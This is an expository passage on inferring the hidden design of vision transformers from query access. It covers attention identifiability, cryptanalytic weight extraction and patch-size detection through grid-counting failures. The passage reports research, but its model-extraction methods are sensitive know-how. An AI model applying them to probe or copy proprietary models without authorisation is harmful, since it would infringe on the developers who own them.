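# Identifying the internal components of vision transformers with statistical methods and black-box access

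## The parts of a vision transformer and the kinds of access to them

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that splits an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector and processes the vectors with attention, an operation that moves information between any two patches. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced it as an image classifier. The transformer design came from machine translation (Karim and Wildes, 2023, *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation*), and Dosovitskiy and colleagues changed it as little as they could, using image patches in place of words. Their largest model correctly classified 88.55% of the test images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. It roughly matched the best convolutional networks of the time, an older family that slides small filters across the image, and took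 less computation to train.

According to *Steal the Patch Size* (Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), most vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, now encode the image with a ViT-like network. The companies that sell these models typically keep the details of the encoder private, but customers can still send images and read the answers. How much an investigator can learn about the model's internals from those answers depends on what counts as a part of the model and on what the investigator is allowed to do besides sending images. Even unlimited queries leave some of the internals undetermined.

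### One image through a ViT-B/16

In the name ViT-B/16, "B" stands for the Base size and 16 is the side length of a patch in pixels. Anyone can download the model. According to its Hugging Face page, *Vision Transformer (base-sized model)*, the software first resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels. It then subtracts 0.5 from each colour value and divides the result by 0.5, which changes the scale from 0 to 1 to −1 to 1.

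The model next cuts the image into 14 × 14 = 196 non-overlapping patches, since 224 / 16 = 14. Each patch has 16 × 16 pixels in three colours, or 768 numbers. In a step called the linear embedding, the model multiplies these numbers by a learned matrix to get a new vector, also of 768 numbers. The two lengths match by coincidence, since the Large size turns the same 768 pixel values into 1,024 numbers. The length of the new vector is the width of the model, written $D$, and it stays the same through every layer.

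The vectors that a transformer processes are called tokens. The model starts with the 196 patch vectors and puts one more token in front of them, the class token, which belongs to no patch and starts out identical for every image. It then adds a position embedding to each of the 197 tokens, which is a learned vector for that place in the sequence. Without position embeddings, shuffling the patches would leave the final answer unchanged. The position embeddings contain no information about the layout of the image when training starts, but Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that neighbouring patches ended up with similar ones.

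The tokens now pass through 12 layers, each of which has an attention step and a feed-forward step. Writing $\mathbf{z}_{\ell-1}$ for the table of tokens that enters layer $\ell$:

$$\mathbf{z}'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{z}_{\ell-1})) + \mathbf{z}_{\ell-1}, \qquad \mathbf{z}_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{z}'_\ell)) + \mathbf{z}'_\ell$$

LN is layer normalisation, which brings each token's numbers to a common scale. MSA is multi-head self-attention, and MLP is the feed-forward unit. In both steps, the model adds the result to the existing tokens instead of replacing them.

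Attention happens in heads, 12 per layer and 144 in the whole model. A single head computes

$$[\mathbf{q}, \mathbf{k}, \mathbf{v}] = \mathbf{z}\,U_{qkv}, \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{q}\mathbf{k}^{\top}}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{SA}(\mathbf{z}) = A\mathbf{v}$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ is the normalised table of tokens, 197 rows by 768 columns. The learned matrix $U_{qkv}$ turns each row into a query vector in $\mathbf{q}$, a key vector in $\mathbf{k}$ and a value vector in $\mathbf{v}$, each of length $D_h = 64$. (A query vector is unrelated to a query in the sense of an input submitted to the model.) The product $\mathbf{q}\mathbf{k}^{\top}$ is a 197 by 197 table whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ measures how well the query vector of token $i$ matches the key vector of token $j$. Dividing by $\sqrt{D_h}$, which is 8, keeps these scores from growing with the length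 of the vectors. The softmax then makes every entry positive and every row sum to one. The resulting table $A$ holds the attention weights, where $A_{ij}$ is the weight of token $j$'s value vector in the average computed for token $i$. The last product, $A\mathbf{v}$, computes these averages.

The model concatenates the outputs of the 12 heads into 12 × 64 = 768 numbers per token and multiplies them by another learned matrix. This matrix can be split into 12 blocks, one per head, so the result of the attention step is a sum of 12 contributions, and removing a head deletes its term from the sum.

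The feed-forward unit processes each token separately. It expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a fixed nonlinear function called GELU to each, and compresses the result back to 768. Interpretability researchers call each of the 3,072 intermediate values a neuron. The unit holds about two thirds of a layer's weights (4.7 million of 7.1 million), and the 12 layers together hold nearly all of the model's 86 million. Only attention moves information between tokens, so everything the class token holds about the image reaches it through the attention heads.

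After the twelfth layer, the model normalises the class token one last time and discards the other 196 tokens. A linear output layer turns the class token's 768 numbers into 1,000 logits, one score for each ImageNet class, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

### Two senses of "component"

Identifying the components of this network can mean finding its design parameters or its functional parts. Design parameters are numbers that the developers fixed before training. Here the patch size is 16, the width is 768, the depth is 12, and each layer has 12 heads. A functional part is a piece of the trained network, such as a head or a neuron, that does a certain job which emerged during training and wasn't chosen by anyone.

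Design parameters have definite values that the developer can look up in a configuration file. They tend to come in standard sets. Dosovitskiy and colleagues took the Base and Large sizes from BERT, an earlier language model, and added a Huge size with 32 layers, a width of 1,280 and 16 heads. An outsider can therefore often choose among a few candidates. Hu and colleagues make the same point about image preprocessing, where common practices leave a narrow range to search. The number of heads is probably the hardest parameter to identify. Designers usually set the length of a head's vectors to the width divided by the number of heads, so 12 heads of 64 dimensions and 6 heads of 128 need the same number of weights.

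No file lists a vision transformer's functional parts. In an early attempt to identify them, published with the original model, Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured the average distance across the image from which each attention head gathers information, weighted by the attention weights. Some heads in the lowest layers already drew on most of the image, while others in the same layers drew only on nearby regions. This local attention was less pronounced in hybrid models that run a convolutional network first, which suggests that the local heads do the work of early convolutions. The measurement shows where a head collects its information, but finding out whether the classification depends on that head requires an experiment that switches it off.

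### The ladder of access

Auditors and security researchers usually sort access into black-box, grey-box and white-box, but "grey-box" has no settled meaning. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define it as limited access to a model's inner workings, which can include neuron activations or just the output probabilities. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add logits and some forms of further training. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) instead uses the term for access to the logs, prompts and tool records of a company that deploys another firm's model.

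It is safer to classify access by what the investigator gets back, which gives five levels. Black-box access, which lets the investigator only submit inputs and read outputs, covers the lowest two.

At the lowest level of access, the investigator gets only a label or a piece of text, as when a person uploads a photograph to a chatbot and asks what it shows. One label out of 1,000 carries at most about ten bits of information, so any inference about the model's internal components needs many queries. Documentation may help a little. OpenAI tells customers that some of its models cover an image with patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and that GPT-6 Astra at its "high" setting shrinks a 2048 by 2048 image to 1600 by 1600 to stay within 2,500 patches. However, the company gives these rules for counting billable tokens, and the encoder may use different patches.

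Probabilities or logits make up the second rung, and they add a graded answer: a small change to an image can shift a score without changing the label. The image-labelling service of Google Cloud is a familiar case, with an example response that scores a picture 0.87 for "Street", 0.85 for "Snapshot" and 0.80 for "Night". Those scores add up to more than one, so they cannot be a single softmax over the labels, and an investigator has to notice such things before doing arithmetic on them. With a true softmax the arithmetic is simple. The probability of class $i$ is

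$$p_i = \frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

where $l_i$ is its logit. It follows that $\log p_i - \log p_j = l_i - l_j$, and a full list of probabilities yields every logit up to one shared constant. Services rarely hand over the full list. The reference page OpenAI's *Create a model response* describes an option that returns log-probabilities for the words of an answer, but not every model accepts it: a user thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reproduces an error message that refuses the option for reasoning models.

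With component access, the third level, an investigator can run the model with a chosen part removed or replaced and read the output. *NDIF*, an abstract for a neuroscience meeting, likens such experiments to studies of brain lesions. Component access lets the investigator test one part at a time, which Casper and colleagues point out is impossible with black-box access. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) built a service, described in *NNsight and NDIF*, that lets researchers run experiments inside openly released models hosted by somebody else. In their demonstration, which uses a language model rather than a ViT, forcing three neurons in one layer to a high value reverses the meaning of the output, from "truth" to "lie".

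Activation access lets the investigator read the values that the model computes on the way to its answer. For a single image, a ViT-B/16 produces 197 × 197 attention weights in each of 144 heads, about 5.6 million numbers, against 1,000 logits at the output. The attention distances above were calculated from such weights. The service of Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues lets researchers both read and change internal values, including by saving the output of a layer. A different service could let an auditor disable heads without showing any activations, or show activations without letting the auditor disable heads. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues observe that commercial interfaces do not show activations.

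The fullest form of access is to the weights themselves. A common example is the ViT-B/16 on Hugging Face, which has about 5.5 million downloads in a month. Anyone who has the weights can compute gradients (how the output would respond to a tiny change in any input or weight), train the model further and copy it. Casper and colleagues also describe a slightly more limited form, "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor may run any process on the model but cannot take the weights away. Someone with the weights can read most of the design parameters off the shapes of the matrices. Having the weights does not make it any clearer what a given head does, which is why so much work on functional parts uses models that anyone can download.

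The methods for studying a ViT fall out as follows.

| What the method is after | Sense of "component" | Lowest rung that can suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Patch size and input resizing | Design parameter | Label or text |
| Width, from the rank of the outputs | Design parameter | Probabilities or logits |
| Depth and number of heads, by comparison with reference models | Design parameter | Label or probabilities |
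| Image features that drive the answer, by noise and masks | Function of the whole model, with no part located | Label or probabilities |
| Parts that a task depends on, by switching them off | Functional part | Component access |
| What an attention head does | Functional part | Activation access |

### Null hypothesis and p-value

At every level of access, the investigator gets numbers that vary from image to image, and some patterns in them will arise by chance. The usual safeguard starts from a null hypothesis, which is the assumption that the effect being tested does not exist. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true.

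Suppose someone switches off one attention head and runs ten unrelated photographs of dogs through the model. The probability of "dog" falls for nine of them and rises for one. The null hypothesis is that a fall and a rise are equally likely for each photograph. Ten photographs then have 1,024 equally likely patterns of falls and rises, of which ten have exactly nine falls and one has ten, so the p-value is 11/1,024, or about 0.011. This is the chance of seeing nine or more falls if the null hypothesis is true, not the probability that the head is irrelevant. It also doesn't measure how far the probability of "dog" fell, since a tiny but consistent drop would give the same p-value.

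Hu and colleagues used a p-value threshold of 0.001, stricter than the 0.05 that many fields accept by convention, to decide which of two resolutions a hidden model resizes its images to. Their null hypothesis was that both candidates agree equally well with the model's outputs, and they preferred one only if they could reject that hypothesis.

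## What queries can and cannot determine

A part of a network is identifiable if the network's input-output behaviour, given unlimited queries, determines it uniquely. If two different sets of weights produce the same output for every possible input, queries cannot distinguish them. Konda (2026), in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, states that an audit can use outputs to settle a claim about a model's internals only if the claim is true of every set of weights that computes the same function, or false of every such set. An investigator should therefore check whether a part is identifiable before looking for it.

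Most of the known results on what queries can determine about attention date from 2026. They concern the learned matrices of simplified attention layers whose inputs the investigator controls completely, and only some of them carry over to a ViT. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) used "identifiability" in a different sense, applying it to the attention weights that a language model computes from those matrices for a given input.

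### A single attention head

Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, began with one attention head that returns one number. The input $X$ is a sequence of $N$ tokens $\mathbf{x}_1, \dots, \mathbf{x}_N$, each a vector of $d$ numbers, and the output is

$$f(X) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i\,\mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\mathbf{v}, \qquad (\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_N) = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{x}_1^{\top}W\mathbf{x}_N, \dots, \mathbf{x}_N^{\top}W\mathbf{x}_N)$$

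The matrix $W$ determines the last token's attention weight on each token, and the value vector $\mathbf{v}$ maps each token to a number. The output is the average of those numbers, weighted by attention.

This model has no separate query and key matrices, because its outputs depend only on their product, $W = K^{\top}Q$. Doubling every entry of $Q$ and halving every entry of $K$ leaves $W$ unchanged. More generally, for any invertible matrix $P$, replacing $Q$ with $PQ$ and $K$ with $(P^{-1})^{\top}K$ gives $K^{\top}P^{-1}PQ = K^{\top}Q$. A change of weights that does not change the function is called a parameter symmetry. The value matrix and the head's block of the output matrix have the same symmetry.

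A ViT-B/16 has about 1.2 million independent ways to change its weights without changing any output. This count is a derivation, not a reported result. Each head's vectors have length 64, so $P$ has 64 × 64 = 4,096 free entries, and there are two such matrices for each of the 144 heads. Someone with only black-box access therefore cannot recover a head's query matrix, however many queries they make.

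Bhattamishra and colleagues recover the remaining parameters, $W$ and $\mathbf{v}$, exactly in two phases. The first phase uses queries with one token. The softmax of a single score is always 1, so the output is $\mathbf{x}^{\top}\mathbf{v}$. Sending the vector $\mathbf{e}_i$, which has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, returns the $i$-th entry of $\mathbf{v}$, so $d$ queries are enough to recover all of $\mathbf{v}$.

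The second phase uses two tokens, $\mathbf{u} + \mathbf{e}_j$ and $\mathbf{e}_j$, where the investigator chooses $\mathbf{u}$. With only two scores, the softmax becomes a sigmoid, $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, of the difference between them. That difference is $\mathbf{u}^{\top}W\mathbf{e}_j$. If the model returns $y$, the attention weight on the first token and the score difference follow:

$$\alpha = \frac{y - v_j}{\mathbf{u}^{\top}\mathbf{v}}, \qquad \mathbf{u}^{\top}W\mathbf{e}_j = \sigma^{-1}(\alpha) = \ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

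In a model with $d = 2$, $v_1 = 1$ and $W_{11} = 0.5$, an investigator who has already found $v_1$ with a one-token query can find $W_{11}$ with a two-token query. The tokens (2, 0) and (1, 0) have values 2 and 1, and the model returns 1.6225. This output is a weighted average of the two values, so the weight on the first token must be 0.6225. The inverse sigmoid of 0.6225 is ln(0.6225/0.3775) = 0.5, which is $W_{11}$.

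Each two-token query gives one linear equation for column $j$ of $W$, so $d$ queries give the column and $d^2$ give the matrix. If some entry of $\mathbf{v}$ is zero, the matching probe returns nothing useful, and the investigator adds a direction in which $\mathbf{v}$ is nonzero. If $\mathbf{v}$ is zero everywhere, the output is always zero, so no query can recover $W$. The total is $d^2 + d$ queries, or 590,592 at the ViT-B/16 width of 768.

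A head with short query and key vectors needs fewer queries. If these vectors have length $r$, then $W$ has rank at most $r$, meaning that at most $r$ of its rows are linearly independent. Bhattamishra and colleagues send random pairs of tokens, $\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{b}$, and each pair yields the number $\mathbf{a}^{\top}W\mathbf{b}$. Among the matrices that fit all the measurements, they choose the one with the smallest sum of singular values. With on the order of $rd$ queries, this matrix is exactly $W$ with high probability. For $r = 64$ and $d = 768$, $rd$ is 49,152, but the theorem does not specify the constant that multiplies it. A matrix of that size and rank has 64 × (2 × 768 − 64) = 94,208 free parameters, about a sixth of its 589,824 entries.

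### Noisy and yes-or-no outputs

The inverse sigmoid makes this method sensitive to small errors in the output. Its slope is $1/(\alpha(1-\alpha))$, which is 4 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches 0 or 1. In the worked example, an output that is 0.01 too high moves the estimate of $W_{11}$ from 0.5 to 0.54. If $W_{11}$ were 10, the true attention weight would be 0.99995. An output 0.01 too low would then give an estimate of 4.6, and an output 0.01 too high would give a weight above 1, which has no inverse sigmoid.

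Bhattamishra and colleagues fix this by shrinking the probes until the score difference lies between −0.5 and 0.5, where the slope stays below 5. The method still takes on the order of $d^2$ queries, but the investigator must know an upper bound $B$ on the overall size of $W$, and the nonzero entries of $\mathbf{v}$ must be no smaller than some $\mu$. The proof guarantees recovery of $W$ to within $\varepsilon$ if the outputs are accurate to order $\mu\varepsilon/(B^2 d)$. With $d = 768$, $B = 10$, $\mu = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the constants in the proof bring this to about $10^{-10}$. Less accuracy may be enough, but ordinary 32-bit arithmetic carries only about seven digits. Repeating a query doesn't reduce the error, because under the proof's assumptions the same input always returns the same error.

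Now suppose the model returns only whether $f(X)$ is positive. Queries can then recover the direction of $\mathbf{v}$ but not its length, because doubling $\mathbf{v}$ does not change the sign of $f(X)$. To find the direction, the investigator sends random one-token queries, multiplies each token by $+1$ if the answer was yes and $-1$ if it was no, and averages the results. The average points along $\mathbf{v}$. This is a simple case of reverse correlation.

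To find an entry of $W$, the investigator lengthens one component of a two-token query while shortening another. Bhattamishra and colleagues show that the answer flips exactly once along the way. Bisection locates the flip, which gives the entry, using only a logarithmic number of queries per entry. Finding the direction of $\mathbf{v}$ takes more queries because the rest of the method needs it to be very accurate, and the bound on the number of queries for this step grows roughly as $d^3$. The method also requires that no entry of $\mathbf{v}$ be close to zero. Even one-bit answers can therefore determine the weights of an attention head, but an investigator using a service that returned only labels would need many queries.

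### Several heads

With several heads, the outputs add up, and Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that the sum can hide how the heads divide the work. Let two heads have the same matrix $W$. They then compute the same attention weights $\alpha$ for every input. Let the value vectors be $0.3\,\mathbf{b}$ and $0.7\,\mathbf{b}$ in one model and $0.5\,\mathbf{b}$ each in another. With the tokens as the rows of $X$,

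$$\alpha^{\top}X(0.3\,\mathbf{b}) + \alpha^{\top}X(0.7\,\mathbf{b}) = \alpha^{\top}X\mathbf{b} = \alpha^{\top}X(0.5\,\mathbf{b}) + \alpha^{\top}X(0.5\,\mathbf{b})$$

The two models give the same output for every input, so no query can distinguish them. Access to the components could distinguish them, because switching off the first head removes 30% of the output in one model and 50% in the other. Bhattamishra and colleagues conclude that multi-head attention is not identifiable from queries without further assumptions.

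The counterexample requires two heads with exactly the same $W$. The same paper shows that if the heads operate in mutually orthogonal subspaces, the outputs determine every head, though not their order. Suppose tokens have four numbers, one head uses only the first two, and another uses only the last two. Only the first head responds to a query whose tokens are zero in the last two places, so the single-head method applies. Designing such queries in practice requires knowing the subspaces beforehand. In a ViT, all 12 heads of a layer read the same 768 numbers and nothing requires them to use separate subspaces, so this condition is of limited use.

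In *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, Kim and Kim (2026) removed the condition. They merge heads that share a $W$ by adding their value vectors, and drop a merged head if the sum is zero. The outputs determine everything that remains except the order of the heads. In the counterexample, the investigator can therefore learn $W$ and $\mathbf{b}$ but not the 0.3/0.7 split.

Their method sends one odd token, $\mathbf{q} + \mathbf{u}$, followed by $m$ copies of $\mathbf{q}$. In head $h$, let $r_h$ be the exponential of the odd token's score advantage over a copy, and $c_h$ the difference between their values. The odd token then gets an attention weight of $r_h/(m + r_h)$, and the output changes, relative to a query with $\mathbf{q}$ alone, by

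$$R(m) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{c_h r_h}{m + r_h}$$

Each head's contribution shrinks at its own rate as the number of copies grows. For a head with $r_h = 1$, the weight on the odd token falls from 0.5 with one copy to 0.1 with nine. For a head with $r_h = 3$, it falls from 0.75 to 0.25. The values of $R$ at $m = 1, 2, \dots, 2H$ are enough to find every $r_h$ and $c_h$. The solution does not label the values by head, so Kim and Kim also query sums of the chosen vectors. The score for a sum equals the sum of the individual scores only within one head, which shows which values belong together. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Multi-Head Softmax Attention Models*, recovered multi-head attention from repeated tokens in the same month.

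Recovering $H$ heads takes exactly $4Hd^2 - 2H + 1$ queries, or 28,311,529 for 12 heads at width 768, with at most 25 tokens in each. That number is large but conceivable. Precision is the bigger obstacle. When Kim and Kim ran the method on randomly generated models with 180-digit arithmetic, it recovered every head every time. They then rounded only the outputs to double precision, about 16 digits, and counted a run as a success if the error in the weights was below 0.01. With tokens of three numbers, 99 of 100 runs succeeded for two heads, one of 100 for four heads, and none for eight.

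When two heads have slightly different matrices, the model is close to the counterexample, and its outputs barely distinguish the heads. Kim and Kim show with a two-head construction that the method can amplify an output error by an arbitrarily large factor even when the heads are required to differ. Exactly equal heads should almost never occur in a trained network, but similar ones may be common. *SHViT* (2024) compared the outputs of heads in trained vision transformers and reported considerable redundancy among heads in the later stages. This is only a hint that real heads would be hard to separate, because similar outputs do not prove similar matrices.

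*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem from *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) about two multi-head layers that compute the same function. If the matrices have full rank and no two heads share a $W$, the layers have the same number of heads and differ only in the order of the heads and in the invertible matrices described above. These conditions hold for almost all weights, so a single layer with twelve heads of 64 dimensions generally cannot compute the same function as one with six heads of 128, because the first has twelve distinct matrices of rank 64 and the second has six of rank 128. This conclusion is derived from Kim and Kim's result.

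The way a model encodes position also affects what queries can determine. Tran and colleagues find that adding position vectors to the tokens, as in the original ViT, leaves the symmetries of attention unchanged. Rotary encoding, a newer scheme, rotates the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position. This puts a rotation between $Q$ and $K$, so most choices of $P$ no longer cancel. For vectors of length 64, the number of free parameters in $P$ drops from 4,096 to 64.

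### A complete block

The investigator can cancel the nonlinearity in simple versions of the feed-forward unit that follows attention. Bhattamishra and colleagues query $X$ and then $-X$. Flipping the sign of every token leaves the attention scores unchanged and flips the sign of the values. Their unit uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(u) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-u) = u$. Subtracting the two responses therefore leaves the output of a plain attention head. GELU, which the ViT uses, has the same property because it equals $u\,\Phi(u)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $u\,\Phi(u) + u\,\Phi(-u) = u$. This works only if the unit has no constant terms.

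Queries can also expose feed-forward weights. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) reports that someone who chooses the inputs and sees the raw outputs can recover the directions of the hidden weight vectors in units with GELU. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez et al., 2026) likewise concludes that smooth nonlinear functions do not protect a network against extraction. The order of the neurons remains arbitrary, as with heads.

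In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) recovered a full block, including its heads, feed-forward unit, normalisation and the additions around each step. Their largest block had a width of 256, eight heads and about a million weights, and the attack used between a quarter and half a query per weight. At ordinary precision, the recovered block's outputs on new inputs differed from the original's by less than one part in a million in 32-bit arithmetic and by about 0.1% in one common 16-bit format.

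This is much better than the failures at double precision above, partly because each query returned a vector of $d$ numbers instead of one. Zheng and colleagues also avoided solving for the fading rates, which is numerically unstable, and refined all the recovered weights jointly at the end. They assumed that the investigator knows the architecture and all its dimensions and can submit any token vectors up to a maximum length. The blocks were synthetic, with one layer each and no position embeddings. They describe concurrent work by Lin and colleagues that extends extraction to several layers, again in small synthetic models, but with 128-bit arithmetic and access to the final vectors of all tokens.

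### What changes in a vision transformer

Someone who sends images to a ViT-B/16 has far less control, and the limits below follow from its architecture. The model always processes 197 tokens, so one-token and two-token queries are impossible. Repeating a token is also impossible, because the model adds a different position embedding to each patch, which turns identical patches into different tokens. An image with one odd patch and 195 identical ones therefore does not reproduce Kim and Kim's query, and changing the number of odd patches is not equivalent to changing $m$.

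The worked example fails if the model uses layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Both (2, 0) and (1, 0) become (1, −1), so the two tokens get equal attention whatever $W$ is, and the response contains no information about $W_{11}$. Zheng and colleagues show that this problem can be overcome, but only if the investigator can choose the token vectors.

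Pixels restrict those vectors further. Pixel values are bounded and usually change in steps of 1/255, so an investigator cannot make a probe arbitrarily small to keep the inverse sigmoid in its safe range. In the Large model with 16-pixel patches, 768 pixel values determine a token of 1,024 numbers, so at least 256 dimensions are out of reach of any patch.

The class token also limits what queries can determine. In the methods above, the investigator chooses the last token, whose attention produces the output. In a ViT, the class token has that role, and its input to the first layer is the same for every image. Its attention scores in that layer therefore depend on $W$ only through the fixed vector $W\mathbf{x}_{\text{class}}$, which has 768 numbers, whereas $W$ has 589,824. A single-layer ViT would discard the attention outputs of all other tokens, so even unlimited queries could not identify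 most of $W$. In a deeper ViT, the rest of the first layer's $W$ affects the output only through the patch tokens, whose outputs feed into later layers.

At the start of 2026, *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) listed the identifiability of deep nonlinear attention as unsolved. Konda has since settled it for stacks of single-head softmax layers with nothing between them. For almost all weights, the outputs determine each layer's attention scores and the product of all the value matrices. An exception occurs when one layer has $W = 0$. That layer outputs the same average for every token, so the tokens entering later layers are identical, and any $W$ in those layers gives the same outputs.

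Near that point, the later layers are still identifiable in theory, but their effect on the outputs is almost undetectable in practice. Konda scales all the query and key weights by a small factor $t$ and asks how much a slight change in one layer's weights moves the outputs. The effect shrinks as $t$ for the first layer, $t^5$ for the second, $t^{17}$ for the third and $t^{53}$ for the fourth. At $t = 0.1$, the fourth layer's effect is smaller than the first layer's by a factor of $10^{52}$, up to constants. In another test, Konda assumes every weight but one is known. Output noise with a standard deviation of 0.00000016 then makes the average error in estimating that weight larger than the weight itself.

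These exponents do not apply to a ViT, which has several heads per layer and adds each step's result to the existing tokens. Konda notes that these additions can counteract the loss of contrast between tokens. This work does not measure how much queries can reveal about the deeper layers of a trained ViT.

### Reasonable targets for image queries

Individual heads are a poor target for someone who can only send images, mainly because the known recovery methods require token vectors that no image can produce, and several of them require outputs more precise than a service returns. The counterexample of Bhattamishra and colleagues is a lesser reason, since it covers only heads that share a $W$. Even a perfect recovery would give an unordered set of heads, so it could show that some head in a layer attends to nearby patches, but not that this is the fifth head in the developer's file.

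Design parameters are more promising, although the outputs do not always determine them. If a thirteenth layer with all its weights set to zero were added to a ViT-B/16, each step in that layer would add zero to the tokens, so the model's outputs would not change. A head with a zero value matrix also has no effect on the outputs. Depth and the number of heads are therefore recoverable only if every part of the network affects the outputs, which is a mild assumption for a trained commercial model.

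Queries can determine width more reliably. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that, under standard conditions, models with the same behaviour have final-layer representations that differ only by an invertible affine map (an invertible matrix and a shift). Such a map can mix the coordinates, so it makes little sense to try to recover any one of them. It preserves the number of coordinates, which is the width, and this number is reflected in the rank of the logits.

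Queries can most reliably determine properties of the model's overall input-output behavior. For example, enough queries will show whether an image feature raises the score for "dog", because this depends only on the model's outputs. Two ViTs that produce the same outputs for every image will share all such properties, even if they distribute the computation across their attention heads quite differently.

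## Finding the patch size and the input resizing

Patch size is probably the easiest design parameter to find from outside, because the model cuts every image at fixed places and an investigator can choose what to put there. Hu and colleagues sent pictures of coloured grids to vision-language models, asked how large each grid was, and found that the models failed at regularly spaced cell sizes. The spacing between failures reveals the patch size. If the model resizes images before cutting them, a longer version of the procedure can also recover the internal resolution. Both procedures need only text answers, the lowest level of access.

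### Why some grids are hard to count

The test image is an $N \times N$ grid of square cells, each $D$ pixels wide, with $N = 6$ in most of the experiments. Each cell gets one of eight colours at random, and the model has to report $N$. Hu and colleagues chose the number of colours carefully because with too many, a model can count the different colours along one row without looking for edges, and with too few, it guesses regardless of cell size.

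Suppose the patches are 16 pixels wide. If the cells are 32 pixels wide, the five inner edges in each direction lie at 32, 64, 96, 128 and 160 pixels. These are all multiples of 16, so every patch lies inside one cell and contains a single colour. If the cells are 37 pixels wide, the edges lie at 37, 74, 111, 148 and 185 pixels, and none falls on a patch boundary. The patch from pixel 32 to pixel 48 has five columns of pixels from the first cell and eleven from the second, so its token contains direct evidence of an edge.

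Counting cells depends on finding the edges between them, and in the 32-pixel grid no token contains an edge. The same is true whenever $D = kP$, where $P$ is the patch size and $k$ is a whole number. Accuracy should therefore drop at every multiple of the patch size and recover in between. Hu and colleagues compare this to language models that miscount the letters in "strawberry" because their tokens hide individual letters.

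They describe the aligned edges as erased, which is too strong, because neighbouring patches usually still differ in colour and the position embeddings record where each patch belongs, so the tokens together still determine the grid. In *Grid2Matrix*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this information survives in two open models, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. They froze each model's image encoder and trained a small network to read the colours of a grid from the encoder's outputs. When each cell covered exactly one patch, in a 32 by 32 grid, the network got every cell right. When the complete Qwen3-VL was asked to write out a much easier 12 by 12 grid as numbers, it got only 35% of the cells right, compared with 33% for guessing.

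The failure therefore seems to happen largely after the encoder, when the language model has to use what the tokens contain. Alignment also helped the small network, whose accuracy had local peaks at 32 by 32 and 48 by 48 cells, where the cells and patches line up regularly. This doesn't contradict Hu and colleagues, because when a patch has a single colour, the colour is easier to read but the edge is harder to find. To infer the patch size, an investigator only needs accuracy to change at regular intervals, whatever the reason.

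### Sweeping the cell size

In the first stage, the investigator keeps $N$ fixed and varies $D$, sending a batch of grids with fresh random colours at each cell size and recording the accuracy, the share of answers that give the right $N$. Hu and colleagues used 200 grids for each cell size and repeated the experiment six times. Repetition matters because the colours are random and commercial services can give different answers to the same query even at their least random setting. The standard error of the accuracy is at most 3.5 percentage points with 200 grids and at most 1.4 with 1,200.

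Some models process a small image at roughly the size the user sent, which Hu and colleagues call dynamic resolution. For these models, the sweep gives the patch size directly. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini dropped at cell sizes of 32, 48, 64 and 80 pixels, which implies 16-pixel patches. Grids of 5 by 5 and 7 by 7 cells gave the same result, as the explanation predicts, because alignment depends on the cells' size, not their number.

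Other models resize every image to a fixed $S \times S$ pixels, which hides the pattern because changing $D$ then has almost no effect. Each cell of a 6 by 6 grid is $S/6$ pixels wide after resizing, whatever $D$ was. With $S = 512$, that is 85.3 pixels, or 5.33 patches of 16 pixels, so the cells never line up with the patches. An 8 by 8 grid would have 64-pixel cells and would line up at every $D$.

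GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, gave a fairly smooth curve with no repeating dips. This is only weak evidence of fixed resizing, because the dips could also be missing if the image was strongly smoothed or if the model always counted correctly.

### Testing for a period

It is easy to see a regular pattern in a jagged curve, so Hu and colleagues used a statistical test. For each candidate period $T$, they divided the cell sizes into those that are multiples of $T$ and those that are not. Let the first group have $n_0$ accuracies with mean $\bar{y}_0$ and variance $s_0^2$, and let the second have $n_1$, $\bar{y}_1$ and $s_1^2$. The Welch statistic is

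$$t(T) = \frac{\bar{y}_0 - \bar{y}_1}{\sqrt{s_0^2/n_0 + s_1^2/n_1}}$$

The statistic is the difference between the two mean accuracies divided by the variation expected in that difference. A strongly negative value means accuracy is lower at multiples of $T$.

For example, suppose a short sweep has ten cell sizes. Two are multiples of 16, with accuracies of 0.2 and 0.3. The other eight have a mean accuracy of 0.8 and a variance of 0.01. The first two have a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.005, so

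$$t(16) = \frac{0.25 - 0.8}{\sqrt{0.005/2 + 0.01/8}} \approx -9.0$$

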